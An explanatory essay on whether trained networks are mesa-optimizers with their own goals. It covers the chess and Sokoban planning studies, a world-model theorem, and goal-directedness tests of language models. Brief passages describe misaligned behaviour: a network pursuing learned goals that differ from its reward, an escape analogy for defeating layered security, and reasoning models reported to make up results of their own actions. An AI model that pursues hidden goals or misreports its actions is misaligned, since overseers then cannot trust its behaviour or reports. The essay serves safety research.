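The forum post *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* raises two objections. The first is that humans don't seem to meet the definition, though they are the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, with evolution as the base optimizer. People mostly walk around, eat and talk without searching through options. The author suspects that even when people deliberate, they consider at most three or four options, so the habits that suggested those options have already done most of the selecting. The author also doubts that the brain compares the options by an explicit objective.

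A commenter replies that a system doesn't have to search all the time for its searches to matter, and gives the example of three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol reads and chats, and would leave only if she happened to find a door open. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on his escape. If the prison has five layers of security that each fail independently 10% of the time, all five will fail for Carol once in 100,000 times. Bob will look for a way to make all five fail together, and so will Alice, a little sooner. This seems a good answer to the point about habits, but it leaves open whether Bob's brain contains anything like an explicit objective.

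The second objection is more damaging. A system that doesn't count as an optimizer under Hubinger and colleagues' definition could still fail in the way they feared. Suppose a small network learns to move around a maze that contains chests and keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network could learn to follow the wall until it sees a key and then move toward it. This involves no real search, yet the network might keep collecting keys in mazes where they are useless.

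One of the paper's writers largely accepts this in the comments. They are happy to drop the claim that such systems are optimizers, and want to keep only the claim that a system's goals can differ from the reward that shaped it. The paper assumes that search is enough to produce coherent goals, though according to a footnote it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. So finding no search inside a network does not show that the network is safe.

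### Selection and control

Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* that the word "optimizer" covers two kinds of process. A *selection* process can try many candidates, get a score for each and keep the best. His example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that might repeatedly propose settings for a neural network, test them and output one. Only the final output matters. A *control* process, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets one attempt, so it can't start over and compare results. Each turn the missile makes affects which targets it can still reach.

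Selection and control also differ in how easily we can measure them. A selection process has an explicit list of options and an explicit score, so a random choice from the list is an obvious baseline for Yudkowsky's measure. An algorithm that tests 1,024 random candidates and keeps the best scores about 11 bits on average. For the missile, the alternatives are flights that never happened, and someone has to decide which ones to imagine. Much of the trouble with baselines therefore comes from applying a measure suited to selection to control systems.

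Demski ranks some control processes by how agent-like they are, with the bottle cap lowest and the thermostat next. A plant is like a very complicated thermostat, with no target written down anywhere. A guided missile may track its target's position, but it probably calculates its course from a formula. A chess program is also a controller, because every move in a real game counts, but it chooses each move by searching. Hubinger and colleagues' definition includes only the chess program, whereas Demski thinks systems become agent-like somewhere before that point in the ranking.

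When a controller contains a search, we can judge it as a selector, by whether it finds options that score well in its model of the world, and as a controller, by whether those options work in the actual world. The woman who presses a button to create paintings, but destroys them instead, may be an excellent selector because her choice scores well in her model, even though she is a terrible controller.

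Selection processes can also produce or contain controllers. Training selects among networks, and the resulting network may then control a robot. A search also involves control, because each test takes time and the search has to choose what to test next. Demski doesn't find a sharp definition of the difference between selection and control. He considers defining control as optimization in which every step counts, not only the end result, but evolution seems to him a clear case of selection, and it doesn't wait for a final result. He ends up suspecting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. We can therefore ask both whether a trained network steers the world toward a target and whether it compares options internally.

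### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) investigated the second question in Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that combines a neural network with a separate search program. They studied only the network, which takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability after a single pass through 15 layers of calculation. Even without the search program, it plays very well, with a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess.

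They began with 900,000 puzzles that each have a single winning move, and kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker network didn't. For *activation patching*, they made a small change to each puzzle, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected the network's move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They ran the network on the changed puzzle and copied its internal values for one square, at one layer, into a run on the original puzzle. If this made the right move less likely, those values had carried information that the network needed.

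One important square was where the player's *next* move would land, after the opponent's reply. Jenner and colleagues found that patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, patching the most influential of the 61 squares that had no special role in each puzzle reduced the log odds by only 0.55, enough to lower a probability from 50% to 37%.

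They also found a single connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's square. Cutting it reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 connections in the same component together. They then trained a *probe*, a small model that reads information out of a network's internal values. It predicted the player's next move with 92% accuracy in positions where the network found a single best line.

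This is good evidence that the network uses information about later moves to choose the present one. It doesn't show how often the network does this, because the researchers chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Looking along one line of play is also different from comparing several. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line, though this varies greatly with the position.

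A network can also look ahead successfully and then output a different move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an earlier layer would have given the winning move, but the final output was a different one. When they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on these puzzles, the look-ahead was still working.

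In 87.3% of the puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The last layers increasingly favoured safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the network's internal values to counter this preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The network also has a second output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the puzzles, this estimate was higher after the winning move than after the move the network chose, so a program that compared the two estimates would have played better.

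Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's objective to determine its behaviour. The chess network shows that this isn't guaranteed, because a habit can override a calculation inside the same network. Someone who finds a search in a network still has to check how much of the output depends on it.

### Planning in Sokoban networks

The chess network was trained to predict which moves a search program would examine most, so it might have learned look-ahead from that program. Networks trained by reinforcement learning to play Sokoban have no search program to imitate. In this puzzle game, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

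*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) shows that the network holds a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) explains much of how the network makes its plans.

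The network stores its working memory in 96 *channels*, each of which has one number for every square of the level. In 59 of them, the numbers represent planned moves. For example, a high number in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers tested this by erasing what the channels remembered from the previous step:

| Channels erased | Fall in the share of levels solved |
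|---|---|
| All 59 plan channels | 57.6% |
| 37 of the plan channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row shows that their greater number isn't the only reason the plan channels matter more. The researchers also rewrote the channels for box and player movements to represent a different action, and the network took that action 88.1% of the time.

They describe the planning in four steps:

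1. The network marks short pieces of path next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends these pieces one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. It prefers to go straight and turns when it can't.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can replace it.
4. Where two pieces of path conflict, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

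The researchers then used this knowledge to improve the network. It had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when they multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4. They found similar structures in four other networks they trained separately.

This looks like a search, because alternative paths compete and the winner guides the player. An explicit objective is harder to find. The network represents where the targets are, but the researchers describe no part that scores a complete plan. The objective of getting boxes onto targets seems to be implicit in the rules for starting, extending and suppressing paths. It seems more sensible to treat explicitness as a matter of degree than to deny that this network optimizes.

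The Sokoban work also comes closest to what Filan wanted, since the researchers read parts of the algorithm directly from the network's weights. But they first had to watch the channels during play to learn what each one meant, and they already knew what a Sokoban plan looks like. Nobody knows in advance what a plan would look like inside a network that does many kinds of tasks.

### What competence across many goals implies

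To plan, a system needs some model of what its actions lead to. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned such a model, however it was built or trained.

Their agent receives a goal as part of its input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. For each goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a certain action in one state leads to a certain other state. Anyone who can see what the agent would do for each goal can then estimate P with an error of at most:

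√[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

On the mouse's icy floor, P was 0.75 for ending up on the chosen side. The largest possible errors are:

| Longest goal (n) | Error if δ = 0.1 | Error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 subgoals | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 101 subgoals | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 subgoals | 0.02 | 0.06 |

So even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on very long goals must have quite an accurate model.

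The proof uses goals that offer a choice. Suppose we ask a mouse to make 100 moves on the ice, aiming for either at most k successes or more than k, and to show its choice with its first action. When k is 50, a competent mouse should aim for more than 50, because it expects about 75 successes. When k is 90, it should aim for at most 90. By finding the value of k at which the mouse switches its choice, we learn that a move succeeds about 75% of the time. With fewer moves, the estimate is much rougher.

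The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed transition probabilities. It also assumes that the agent can see the whole state, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses. Finally, the agent must be able to pursue goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next state even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

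The method was tested on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the goals got longer, at about the rate the theorem predicts.

The theorem shows that a competent policy contains the information in a world model, but as Richens and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan. An enormous table with the right action for every goal and situation would contain the same information. The theorem also takes the agent's goals as given, so we can't use it to find out what a system's goals are. And it doesn't cover a thermostat or a network that only plays Sokoban, because we can't give them other goals.

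Richens and Everitt published a related result in 2024 about changes in the world instead of changes in the goal. An agent that can adapt to enough such changes must have learned a *causal* model. Adapting to changes in the world is closer to counterfactual responsiveness, and Richens and colleagues argue that it requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to changes in the goal. For example, an agent can do well at many goals in a fixed world by knowing that two things always occur together, but if someone intervenes, it may need to know which causes the other.

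### Do language models use what they can do?

A language model that fails at a task may not be trying, or may not be able to do it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's abilities toward a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

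In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. To find out how well the model *can* measure, the researchers separately ask it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulate the towers it would build with equally accurate estimates. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the model's actual ones 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is (17 − 15) ÷ (18 − 15), or about 0.67.

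Under this measure, a weak player who does his best gets the full score, whereas maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a low score to anyone whose results are no better than chance. But to use it, researchers must know which abilities a task needs and be able to test each one separately.

The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times with three, four and five blocks. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of equal height, sometimes with random errors and irrelevant text as distractions. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then went ahead without them, which is hard to explain as a lack of ability.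 The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model and not only about the task.

The two highest scorers were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Companies have since released much more capable models, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. Everitt and colleagues also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often made up the results of their own actions. The test only covers the goal in the prompt, so a model that stops measuring may be pursuing a different goal very well, such as a learned goal of keeping its answers short.

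Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, test a model's behaviour and examine its internals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. It made more mistakes when grids were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference.

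The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key 17% of the time, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games. This behavior resembles a weaker form of that of the hypothetical key-seeking network in the forum post.

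Arghal and colleagues trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal values. The best probes classified about three quarters of the squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one.

If the map shows what the model believes, many of its mistakes come from false beliefs and not from a failure to pursue the goal. Reconstructing beliefs this way would also handle the case of the woman with the button, whom behavioural tests misjudge. But the evidence is weaker than the figure suggests. In an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so even an inaccurate map will make many wrong moves look right by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better overall than the reconstructed one.

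The researchers also didn't show that the model uses this map. Patching the values that the probes read, one layer at a time, didn't change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers patched all the layers at once, and at other points in the text. The chess and Sokoban studies are more convincing on this point, because changing the supposed plan changed the move.

### Does a changeable goal make a weak optimizer?

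A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict text, before any training to follow instructions. If the prompt is the start of a story about a miser, the model continues it differently than it would a story about a saint. One might conclude that base models are weak optimizers, since changing the prompt changes what they pursue.

A system can be easy to retarget and still be a strong optimizer. Flint's vase-moving robot is easy to retarget, and this doesn't make it weaker. The agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem change everything they do when they receive a new goal, and they are the most capable systems the theorem describes. Wentworth's measure, which is how much the outcome reveals about the assigned goal, even increases with this flexibility. If eight prompts name eight different target squares and a model always reaches the right one, the outcome provides 3 bits of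 information about the goal.

The argument does support concluding instead that the model has no lasting goal apart from the prompt. If so, the system that pursues the goal is the model and the prompt together, and a test of the model alone may not detect any goal pursuit.

To show that a base model is a *weak* optimizer, we would need evidence that it pursues a goal badly while the prompt stays the same, or that changes that shouldn't matter divert it. We could state the same goal in ten different wordings, add irrelevant details such as the useless key, and see how often the outcome changes. Everitt and colleagues tried something similar with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, though the goal was the same. The useless-key result and the Gemini result are both evidence of weaker optimization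 in the models tested, but neither model is a base model.

### What each test needs

The criteria differ in how much access they require to a network and its surroundings, and each tends to go wrong in its own way:

| Criterion | What a tester needs | Wrongly passes | Wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improbable outcomes | Many results with the network and with a substitute, such as random actions | A network that happens to hold the one password that matters | A player with a stronger substitute waiting |
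| Convergence on a target | A simulator that can start anywhere and accept disturbances | A network of simple reactions, if we want only agents to pass | A good player who faces a better one |
| Use of information | A way to hide or scramble the network's inputs | A network that responds precisely but to no purpose | A network that learned all it needs during training |
| Adaptation to changed consequences | A world in which actions can have new effects, and a way for the network to find out | A fixed list of reactions, if the tester retrains it after the change | A planner that hasn't learned of the change |
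| Predictability from a goal | A list of possible goals, and samples of actions in varied situations | A network that always goes right, if the cheese is always there | A network whose goal isn't on the list |
| Internal search | The weights, and the ability to read and change internal values | A network that searches and then ignores the result | A network that seeks keys by habit |

An outsider who can only send a model text and read its replies can attempt the first five tests if they can also simulate the world in which the model acts. The last test requires access to the model's weights, which many companies keep private.

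A tester who has the model's weights can still miss information that the model represents. Arghal and colleagues' best probe classified 75.7% of the squares correctly in 11-by-11 grids, but a simpler probe, which could only compute weighted sums of the model's internal values, classified 39.1% correctly. Someone who had tried only the simpler probe might have concluded that the model had almost no map. A more powerful probe carries the opposite risk, because it may compute the answer itself from scattered information that the model never combines. Arghal and colleagues checked for this in probes trained to predict the model's next ten moves. If the probes had been computing the maze solutions themselves, larger ones should have kept doing better, but a probe with two layers did better overall than one with four.
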